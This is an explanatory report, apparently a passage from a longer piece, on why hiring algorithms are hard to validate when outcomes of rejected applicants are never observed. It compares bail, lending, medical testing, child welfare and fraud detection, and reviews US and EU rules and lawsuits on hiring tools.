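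Measurement error in supervisors' ratings makes a difference in performance harder to detect. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.65, the observed difference shrinks to about 0.38 standard deviations, and the chance of detecting it falls to about 64%. To raise that chance back to 80%, the employer needs about 225 hires from above the cut-off and 75 from below.

To avoid the contamination described earlier, neither supervisors nor the people who assign training and shifts can know who was hired by lottery or what anyone scored. The employer should also decide beforehand how to count people who leave before their first rating. If weak hires leave early and the analyst drops them, the hires as a group will look better than they were.

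People who drop out during hiring cause a similar problem. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers added a 30-to-40-minute AI interview to a regular hiring process, and only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed it. Those who finished probably wanted the job more than those who didn't. If 200 of 1,000 invited applicants would succeed, and 80 of them are among the 250 who finish the interview, the finishers' success rate is 32%, compared with 20% for everyone invited, even if the interview reveals nothing about them. A fair comparison covers all the applicants assigned to each procedure, as Jabarian and Henkel's main results do.

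#### Cheaper versions

Most AI tools sit before the interview, so an employer can begin by sending a random sample of rejected applicants to the next stage. This takes interview time but doesn't require hiring anyone the tool rejected. If the interviewers don't know which applicants the tool rejected, and they pass these people as often as the others, the tool is adding nothing at that stage. The result is only as good as the interviews, and the Texas students are a reason to be cautious about interviewers' judgments. But a tool that can't predict performance in a good structured interview probably won't predict job performance well either.

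An inconsistent hiring tool works something like a lottery near the cut-off. Talenteria scored identical applications on both sides of the cut-off of 6 out of 10, so chance decided which ones passed. An employer that scored everyone several times and picked one run at random to make the decision would know how likely each borderline candidate had been to pass. This would provide usable data on candidates near the cut-off, but none on those far below it.

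#### Objections

The strongest moral objection to such a trial is that someone might leave a secure job for one the employer expects them to fail at, without being told. The objection is weaker when the tool is as weak as most seem to be, since 48 in 100 of those below the cut-off would do well in the example. Telling all applicants that some places are filled by lot would answer most of what remains of the objection. But for surgeons or train drivers, where a bad hire can injure someone, a trial should go no further than a simulation or supervised training. The AAF's applicants could fail in training, before they flew any missions.

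The lottery also has a downside for the applicants it displaces. In the mixed design, a quarter of the top 200 miss out. But chance affects who is selected even without a lottery. If an employer ran a tool whose scores have a reliability of 0.75 a second time, about half of the applicants in the top tenth would drop out of it.

Lawyers may worry that the employer will have to defend choosing a low scorer over a high one, and that a finding of no validity could later help someone suing over the tool. A lottery among qualified applicants makes the choice easy to defend, because it treats everyone in it alike, whatever their race, sex or age. The second worry is a real risk to the employer, but it concerns what the trial might find and doesn't make the trial unsound. An exploration bonus needs more care than a lottery, because a model that uses race or sex may award the bonus partly on that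 basis. Li and colleagues' version, which leaves out both, is the safer starting point.

Sample size is the harder obstacle, because few employers hire 300 people into one kind of job within a year or two. A vendor could pool 30 customers who each hire ten people, seven or eight from above the cut-off and two or three from below. It would have to compare hires only with others at the same employer, because one firm's "above average" may be another's "average".

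## Which other gatekeeping systems have the same gap?

Judges, lenders, doctors, child-welfare agencies and payment companies are gatekeepers too. Like employers, they decide who gets access to something and see results mainly for the people they accept. Researchers have filled this gap in the data better in some of these fields than in others, and the reasons help explain why hiring tools are so hard to validate.

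### Bail

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home to wait for trial. The judge wants to know whether the defendant would return to court and stay out of trouble, but that outcome is known only for defendants who are released, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Judges also see things that the data usually lack, such as the defendant's behavior in court and whether relatives have come along.

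*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that a judge often sets a bail amount, which the defendant then pays or doesn't. This further complicates the record, because who gets out depends partly on who can pay. The bail decision may also change the outcome, since a higher amount can make reoffending more likely, according to research cited by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) in *Against Predictive Optimization*.

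In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the researchers could use the contraction test described earlier. In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime, counted to include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. The algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed, so these figures depend partly on estimates of how those people would have behaved.

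A randomised trial avoids some of that estimation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants. Judges saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. They then either demanded cash bail or accepted a signature bond, a promise to return to court.

The trial can compare how often judges demand cash unnecessarily under the two procedures, even though nobody knows how many defendants would return if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 600 in one group and 620 in the other get a signature bond and return to court. Random assignment makes the number who would return if released, N, the same in both groups apart from chance. Judges therefore demanded cash unnecessarily from N − 600 defendants in one group and N − 620 in the other, a difference of 20 whatever N is.

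Seeing the score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Comparing the judges with the score used alone is harder, because nobody knows how defendants who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond. In that comparison, the score was generally less accurate than the judges, and harsher. In 20.7% of the cases that judges decided without seeing the score, the judge allowed a signature bond and the score recommended cash.

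Without such a trial or random assignment to judges, researchers can compare a bail algorithm only with what judges decided, not with the actual risk (*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, 2026). The methods for filling in the missing outcomes all rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

### Lending

A lender sees repayment only on loans it grants. Loan officers may use information that the scoring model lacks, such as a court judgment for debt, to reject an applicant whose score qualified for approval. Lenders have tried for decades to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference.

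Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024) could check whether it works because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo usually approved 20% to 40% of applications. At a 30% approval rate, these figures imply that about 22% of rejected applicants would have repaid. Out of every 1,000 applicants, Monedo would have accepted 183 good borrowers and turned away 157.

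The researchers trained scoring models with nine ways of handling rejected applicants and tested them on the random loans. Only four ranked above ignoring the rejected applicants. The table shows the AUC and the share of loans that would go bad if the lender approved the best-scoring 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Approved loans that go bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
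| Assume that all would have gone bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label each one by the current model's score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Assume somewhat higher risk than accepted applicants with similar scores | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Add estimated labels for a small, selected group of them | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Some developers of hiring tools use the worst method, which is to label everyone the employer didn't interview as a failure. The best method is the researchers' own, bias-aware self-learning, which leaves out most rejected applicants because wrong labels do more harm than missing ones.

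Reject inference was more useful for checking a model than for training it. When the researchers tested a model only on accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12. The error fell to about 0.01 when they added the rejected applicants, repeatedly drew a random outcome for each using an existing score as the probability of default, and averaged the results. For a $375 loan on which the lender loses half the money after a default, they estimated that better training was worth $2.97 per loan and better checking was worth $29.27. Three of the five researchers had worked at Monedo, and the loan terms are assumptions, but the random loans make this unusually strong evidence.

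Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so little unrecorded information affected them. The researchers' method is less suited to lenders whose staff often override the model. In simulations, it no longer outperformed an older method designed to handle unrecorded information once staff overrode more than about a fifth of decisions.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-analyses a German bank's records and concludes, more pessimistically, that the data contain too little information to determine what reject inference is supposed to correct. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted applicants defaulted. Depending on the unseen outcomes of the other 5,780, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a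 model's accuracy while sharply reducing the share of defaulters it catches.

Even the data recorded for both accepted and rejected applicants may not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* uses LendingClub loan data from 2012, in which the amount for a rejected application is what the person asked for, but the amount for an issued loan may be what the credit department allowed. A model's predictions could then reflect how the amounts were recorded rather than how the applicants differ. Hiring data could have the same problem if recruiters clean up only the records of candidates they like.

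### Medical testing

When a doctor doesn't order a test, the data don't show whether the patient has the disease. The doctor may know how much pain the patient is in or how ill they look, and the data often omit both.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer in 54,746 women under 45 from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those. The researchers built a model with two added constraints, in which the chance of being tested rises with the risk of disease, including risk that only the doctor can see.

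The first is the known prevalence of the disease. Public health statistics suggested that about 2% of such women would develop breast cancer. If u is the rate among untested women, then

0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × u = 2%

so u is about 1%. The records alone would allow any value of u from 0% to 100%. Without this constraint, the model wrongly learned that cancer risk first rises and then falls with age. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have mammograms tend to have a particular reason.

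The other constraint relies on doctors' expertise. It assumes that some facts about a woman, such as her height, affect whether she gets a test only through her risk of cancer. The researchers did not assume this for race, deprivation, genetic risk or age, because unequal access, unused information and screening policy could all affect testing.

The researchers could check the model on the untested women who came back for a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk developed cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The model's AUC was 0.63 for both tested and untested women, which is modest but similar to earlier models. The check is imperfect because women who return may differ from those who don't. Employers rarely have even this much information about the people they reject.

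### Child welfare

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. If the agency doesn't, it may never learn whether the child was in danger. The screener may also have heard something in the caller's voice that isn't in the written record.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores child maltreatment reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to Wang and colleagues, it predicts whether a child will go into foster care or be the subject of several reports within two years. The agency can see repeat reports for children it didn't investigate, so it observes part of the outcome for them. But foster care usually follows an investigation, and neighbours may report some families more readily than others. The tool also uses public assistance records, which leave out families who can pay for private help.

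De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' judgments as training labels in cases where experts consistently agree. If screeners close 980 of 1,000 similar reports without an investigation, for example, the developers train the model to treat those reports as low-risk. When screeners are split, the model learns from the outcomes of the families the agency investigated. The agreed cases can also be used to check a model trained only on investigated families. If it gives high scores to reports that almost every screener would close, its developers should find out why before anyone uses it.

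The method supplies labels where rejection is nearly unanimous and weighting therefore has almost no outcomes to use. But experts can agree and still be wrong. In Cowgill's model of recruiters, software can learn that recruiters are biased only if the recruiters are sometimes inconsistent.

### Payment fraud

In payment fraud detection, software usually decides by itself whether to block a payment. When an online marketplace blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. It finds out about fraud in approved payments when a cardholder disputes the charge and the bank reverses it.

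Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem at eBay, where they work. They trained a new blocking system on about 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. The system learned from the actual outcomes of approved payments, but for blocked payments, a language model wrote the rule that decided which choices to reward. The researchers gave the language model 14 pieces of information about each blocked payment, and it relied on two, the newest fraud model's score and the type of buyer.

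When the system was set to stop 80% of fraud by value on payments from April to July 2026, 55% of the value it blocked was fraudulent. The figure was 47% for eBay's existing score and 50% for a version trained only on approved payments. But only approved payments have a fraud label, so the test could not measure how well the system judges the kind of payment eBay already blocks. For those payments, the researchers used one model's output in place of fraud labels, and they warn against treating it as the truth.

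Fraud teams can address the gap more directly by letting some suspicious payments through. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a control group of such payments, and suggests approving payments when the likely loss is small or the model is uncertain. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a similar rule for insurers, who learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. The insurer would investigate the most suspicious claims most often, but not always, and give all other claims a small chance of investigation.

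### Why hiring is among the harder cases

| Decision | Does the hidden outcome appear later? | Do similar cases go to different deciders at random? | How soon and how cleanly can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | No | Roughly, in some courts | Within months; missed court dates cleanly, crime less so |
| Lending | Rarely, unless another lender approves the person | Seldom, as software often decides | Months to years; cleanly |
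| Medical testing | Often, as the disease develops | Seldom | Days for a test, years for later disease; fairly cleanly |
| Child welfare | Partly, through new reports | Possibly, if calls go to whoever is free | Up to two years; poorly |
| Payment fraud | No | No, but a company can approve some payments at random | Weeks to months; fairly cleanly |
| Hiring | Rarely, and only in another job | Seldom | Months to years; poorly |

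Hiring rates poorly in every column, and employers also reject a larger share of people than the other gatekeepers do. The share of people whose outcomes are missing determines how wide the range of possible success rates is. That share was 25% for judges deciding without the score in the bail trial, 49% for mammograms and 59% at the German bank. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, 99.4% of applicants had no performance rating.

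Competition for places makes it harder for employers to find out how rejected applicants would have performed. A lender can approve an extra borrower without refusing anyone else, but an employer with one vacancy has to turn away the person it would otherwise have hired. Monedo could also lose only a few hundred dollars at most on a bad loan, while a bad hire can cost months of salary. Jobs differ more than loans do, so results are hard to pool.

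For most jobs, an employer can safely hire a few people it has doubts about. Judges and child-welfare agencies don't have this advantage, because they can't release dangerous defendants or ignore reports of abuse at random.

### When records alone cannot validate a gatekeeper

The conditions follow from the calculation behind the ranges described earlier. As before, h is the share of one kind of applicant that the gatekeeper accepts, and s is their success rate. If q is the rate at which the rejected people would have succeeded, then

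P(success) = h × s + (1 − h) × q

The records contain h and s but not q.

If Monedo approved 30% of applicants and 61% of those repaid, then based on its records alone, the repayment rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. The true rate, estimated from the random loans, was about 34%, well below the 61% we would get by assuming that rejected applicants were like accepted ones.

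A gatekeeper therefore can't validate its decisions from its own records when all of the following are true:

- It sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, and the others' outcomes don't reach it later.
- It rejects enough people for their outcomes to change the answer.
- It never accepts some kinds of people, or its decisions used relevant information that nobody recorded.
- Neither chance nor differences in leniency between deciders let through some people whom it would normally reject.
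- No reliable outside figure fixes the success rate among everyone who applied.

If the third condition is false, q equals s for each kind of person, and the records give an exact answer. If one of the other conditions is false, the range may only narrow. For example, a lender who knows the overall rate can work out the average of q but still can't tell which rejected applicants would have repaid.

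The third condition has two halves: a complete record of the reasons for decisions, and some outcomes for every kind of applicant. Replacing people with software tends to gain the first and lose the second. Recruiters use information that nobody writes down, but they are inconsistent enough to accept a few people of most kinds. Software that rejects everyone below a cut-off leaves a complete record of its reasons but no outcomes below the cut-off. An employer can have both if it makes a few random exceptions to the software's decisions.

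The remedies from other fields carry over to hiring unevenly:

- Random acceptance works in hiring as it does in lending and fraud, but each case costs more.
- Random assignment of applications to recruiters costs almost nothing. An employer can also randomise which recruiters see the score, as the bail trial did with judges. The difference in good hires then shows how many more good candidates one procedure misses than the other.
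- A known success rate would help as much as known prevalence does in medicine, but no statistics office publishes the share of applicants who would do a job well. An employer would have to estimate it from random hires.
- Agreement among experts is a reasonable label for an applicant without a required licence. It is a poor one for an applicant with a career gap, because recruiters may share a prejudice.
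- Reject inference may help an employer to check résumé software that decides without human overrides. But it needs the data of rejected applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such data raises privacy questions. Estimating outcomes from an existing score is also riskier when, as with most hiring tools, nobody has shown that the score predicts the outcome.

### Are human gatekeepers any better validated?

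Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is one reason to distrust "predictive optimization", their term for software that predicts individuals' futures with machine learning and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight closely, including HireVue's hiring platform, the Allegheny tool, the lender Upstart and COMPAS, a risk score that courts use.

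They identify seven recurring flaws. Some have come up already, such as outcomes that stand in poorly for what the developer cares about, and data that don't represent the people the system will judge. HireVue, they note, trained its models on people employers had already hired, and Upstart had repayment data only for loans it had granted. The other flaws are that:

- accurate predictions don't always lead to good decisions
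- individual lives are hard to predict
- technical fixes can't remove differences in performance between groups
- people have little chance to contest a decision
- people change their behaviour to get a better score

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that the developer has to justify each one. In the 2024 journal version, they say instead that these flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

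Human gatekeepers also lack outcomes for the people they reject, and almost no employer has calculated a validity coefficient for its recruiters. If missing outcomes made a decision-maker illegitimate, few judges, loan officers or hiring managers would be legitimate. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased.

Evidence from bail partly supports the reply. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. But in the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, judges were more accurate than the score. The two studies cover different places and algorithms, and neither result necessarily applies to a recruiter using a résumé screener. Cowgill's experiment, the closest evidence for hiring, favoured the algorithm at one company.

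The reply is strongest against going back to human judgment. It is a weaker defense of vendors, who claim accuracy and charge for it. Vendors also have less excuse for not testing, since software can score old applications quickly and a recruiter can't. A mistake in the software reaches every employer that uses it, while a recruiter's mistakes stay at one firm. Wang and colleagues consider hiring less objectionable than pre-trial detention because candidates can apply elsewhere, but that matters less if the other employers use the same tool.

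Besides human judgment, one alternative to prediction is a partial lottery, which sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among everyone who meets it. Wang and colleagues recommend it because institutions that use one openly admit that nobody can predict success accurately, though they doubt that it suits bail decisions. An employer that used one would also learn the outcomes of qualified people whom a score would have rejected, which its records otherwise lack.

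## Does the law require proof that a hiring tool works?

No general American law requires a hiring method to predict job performance. An employer may choose among applicants by lottery or use a tool whose validity coefficient is zero. Federal law has required evidence of validity only when a method passes a much smaller share of one protected group than of another.

That rule grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The electricity company Duke Power had made a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test a condition of employment. Both requirements kept out Black workers at a higher rate, and neither had a significant relationship to success in the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that such requirements broke the law even if the company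 had not meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this principle disparate-impact liability. Since Congress amended the law in 1991, a case has had three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

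The employer needs evidence about its tool only at the second step, so if every group passes at a similar rate, nobody can use this principle to question whether the tool works.

### What counted as proof

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how an employer can show that a method is job-related. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the Guidelines, a method with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. They accept three kinds of evidence:

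- criterion-related validity, meaning data that show a significant correlation between scores and important parts of the work
- content validity, meaning that the test samples important parts of the job
- construct validity, meaning that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well

The kind of evidence an employer needs depends on the tool. An employer could defend a résumé screener that checks for a required licence by showing that its content matches the job. The Guidelines don't allow that argument for tests of traits such as intelligence or personality, so employers would need to show that scores from games and personality-inference tools correlate with job performance. The Guidelines also don't accept promotional literature or sellers' testimonials as evidence, which would exclude much of what vendors publish.

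Under the Guidelines, a criterion-related study generally needs a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100 employees, that means a correlation of at least about 0.20. Amazon's study of its work simulation included 290 people and found a correlation of 0.12, just above the minimum of about 0.115 for a sample that size.

The Guidelines do not require outcome data on rejected candidates. Under the Guidelines, employers should study people who resemble, as far as feasible, the candidates normally available for the job, but no employer has to hire anyone just to make a study possible. An employer may adjust the correlation for range restriction if it explains the adjustment and also reports the uncorrected figure.

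A tool that works can therefore fail the significance test. An employer that hires the top tenth of applicants strictly by a score with an r of 0.24 would see a correlation of about 0.10 among its staff, as calculated earlier. With 100 hires, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of a significant result. The test can also make a tool look better than it is, because recruiters who hand-pick the high scorers can inflate the correlation.

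### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate-impact liability. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the commission was applying Title VII constitutionally. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the commission was not, and that the Guidelines' validation rules were unlawful.

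The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argued that employers who fear being sued over unequal pass rates will make decisions by race to even them out. It cited the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which gave a promotion exam and then discarded the results because white firefighters had done better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding them violated Title VII. The office also objected to the burden of validation. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and argued that such demands discourage employers from trying new methods.

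Instead of following the Guidelines, the Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. An employer would be liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. A résumé match score would probably pass that standard without any evidence about performance, since comparing a résumé with a job description has a plausible connection to the job.

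The opinion would also make the third step harder for workers. They would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, and would lose if its effectiveness was reasonably debatable. An alternative tool would choose some people the employer rejected, and no one knows how well those people would have done the job, so its effectiveness will nearly always be debatable.

The complaint about burden has some merit, because few employers hire enough people into one job for a good criterion-related study. The Office of Legal Counsel also wrote that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the rules effectively reach nearly all practices. But small differences don't count under the four-fifths rule, and at one vendor that tries to avoid adverse impact, most positions meet that rule. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the opinion would let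 businesses "hire based on performance", according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. Yet the validation rules required employers to show a connection with performance.

The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. On July 1, a group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called it "legally flawed," according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

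### The withdrawal of the Guidelines

The EEOC first rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, on July 6. These are separate from the Uniform Guidelines, for which the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two planned rules. A final rule would withdraw the guidance on validation and is projected to be published in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. A second rule, which is still a proposal, would end the duty to keep validation records.

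On July 31 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, became the first of the agencies to act, issuing an interim rule that removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations. OPM said agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed methods based on a sound job analysis, and it invited comments for 60 days. The rule has limited direct effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

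Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent its own rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review, the last major step before publication. As of early December, there were no reports that the EEOC had issued the rescission, so the Guidelines probably still apply to private employers.

If the rescission takes effect, workers can still sue and employers will still have to defend themselves, because the statute provides both the claim and the defence. Employers would lose an officially accepted way of proving that a method is job-related. Courts might still use the Guidelines' principles, and the EEOC's plan leaves the other agencies free to apply their own versions. The National Law Review article therefore advises employers to keep their validation records.

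### The psychologists' objection

SIOP, the society of work psychologists, opposed rescission before the Justice Department gave its opinion. In *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), it argued that without the Guidelines, "merit" would mean whatever each manager believes it to be. It also expected court decisions and state rules to diverge, making compliance harder for employers in several states. If the government rescinded the Guidelines, SIOP wanted a modern replacement.

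SIOP also wrote that well-designed and validated selection can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. It cited the 2022 re-analysis by Sackett and colleagues, which estimates correlations. Converting those to productivity gains requires further assumptions. If a selection method has a correlation of 0.42 with job performance and an employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, its hires perform about 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant. For that to mean 20% more output, one standard deviation of performance must equal 27% of average output. For 50%, it must equal 68%, which is implausible for most jobs.

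SIOP's members also earn part of their living from validation, but the argument about merit doesn't depend on that. An employer that never checks its scores against performance can't know whether it is hiring on merit. The public may lose less than SIOP suggests, because employers had to document validation studies but not publish them, and most vendors disclosed nothing about validation even when the Guidelines were fully in force.

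### New York's audits

Some newer laws require audits of hiring tools whether or not anyone complains. Under New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, an employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring decision needs an independent bias audit from the past year. It must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

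For a tool that scores candidates instead of passing or failing them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require evidence that the tool predicts anything. Bommasani and colleagues noted that employers have discretion over whether their use of a tool falls under the law, which has limited its effect.

An auditor can also miss adverse impact by combining data. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for each of two jobs. A vendor's tool passes 60% of the men and 30% of the women for one job, and the reverse for the other. The impact ratio is 0.50 for each job, but in the combined data 45% of each group passes and the ratio is 1. The city's published example appears to combine data from all of a vendor's clients.

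Wilson and colleagues' 2021 audit of pymetrics was more thorough than this law requires. They inspected seven of the company's models and found that pymetrics had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact. Like the New York audits, their audit covered fairness but not validity.

### What four million applications showed

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022, under terms that did not let the company change or block their findings. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and the researchers treated the rest as rejected because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

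Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. They corrected for the number of positions tested, since some would show a difference by chance.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
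|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra applications recommended if the group had passed at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

This is compatible with the 2021 audit, which looked at a few models and how pymetrics had trained them. The people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently from the sample used to check a model. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the researchers think they underestimated the problem. Adverse impact alone doesn't make a tool illegal, and the researchers had no data on whether the models chose good workers.

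The researchers also found that, of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, the models rejected 4% for all ten, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions had been independent at the same rate. The positions were not necessarily at different employers.

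Two features of the pymetrics system make repeated rejection more likely. It reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect several applications. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant to two employers that shared a model would get the same score from both.

The study doesn't show how much of the pattern is error, because weak candidates would also face repeated rejection from employers who judged them independently and accurately. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections there were consistent with independent decisions. But the researchers in that experiment had made the résumés about equally attractive, so there were no consistently weak candidates for employers to agree about. The comparison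 therefore doesn't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants.

For 939 applicants, pymetrics also calculated what 495 of its models would have recommended. Every applicant would have passed at least 52. Under a more realistic pattern of applications, people would need to apply to 25 positions for their chance of being rejected from all of them to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

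### Why a shared vendor hides more outcomes

A shared vendor also makes false rejections harder to discover, because when one employer wrongly rejects someone, the mistake can be found only if another employer hires that person. Suppose two employers each pass 58% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, someone rejected by one still has a 58% chance of passing at the other. If both use the same model on the same game results, the chance is zero, and neither firm sees that person work. If they use different models from the same vendor, the chance would be somewhere in between.

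This is an inference, since Bommasani and colleagues had no performance data. It concerns only the screening stage, and people may find work at firms that use a different vendor or no vendor.

A vendor that serves several employers could make better use of existing outcome data. pymetrics gave each applicant one identifier across all its clients, and clients supplied performance data on some employees. If one client hired a person whom another had rejected, the vendor might be able to match the rejection with the person's later performance, though its contracts might forbid that and the two jobs might differ. No single employer could make this comparison. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, as the EU does for large online platforms. Researchers could learn more about validity if such a law covered performance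 records as well as scores.

### The EU's accuracy duties

The EU regulates hiring tools as products. Its AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which subjects it to requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

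Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the vendor must state the level and the measure in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify which outcome a hiring tool should predict accurately. A vendor could report how well its scores agree with recruiters' past decisions, as Eightfold's researchers did, and never mention job performance.

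The accuracy evidence a vendor needs depends largely on the purpose it declares. If it sells a tool to predict job performance, a regulator could reasonably expect accuracy figures based on job performance. If it says the tool ranks résumés by similarity to a job description, agreement with human judgments of similarity might be enough. Technical standards written to support the Act could close this gap by specifying the outcome against which accuracy is measured.

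Vendors must also look for gaps in their training data and collect information about how the system performs after sale, which could include the job performance of people hired. For systems that keep learning, vendors must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. None of these duties requires an employer to find out how rejected candidates would have performed. The detailed documentation goes to regulators on request, so candidates and researchers may never see it.

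### Two lawsuits that could reveal evidence

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents that regulations don't require them to publish. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment and HR software, saying that its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

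The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, so an age claim doesn't depend on the dispute about Title VII. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age either. Under the age discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age. Validation evidence would help with that defence but isn't legally required.

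Workday may hold both the screening scores and the later performance ratings of some clients' employees, because its main product stores personnel records, which can include performance reviews. Mobley's lawyers could ask for any study that compares the two. The public would see the results only if they came out in court filings or at trial. Courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential, and the case could settle first.

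Applicants sued Eightfold in California in January 2026 on a different theory. They argue that its reports on candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that also governs background checks. If they are right, candidates should have received notice, a copy of the report before an employer rejected them because of it, and a chance to correct errors. Eightfold disputes the claims.

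The credit-reporting law also requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", but this usually concerns factual errors about a person, such as a wrong job title or someone else's criminal record. A candidate could win the right to correct an employment date without anyone having to show that the score predicts performance. The case could still reveal whether recruiters saw the scores before deciding whom to interview, which would help outsiders judge Eightfold's accuracy figures.
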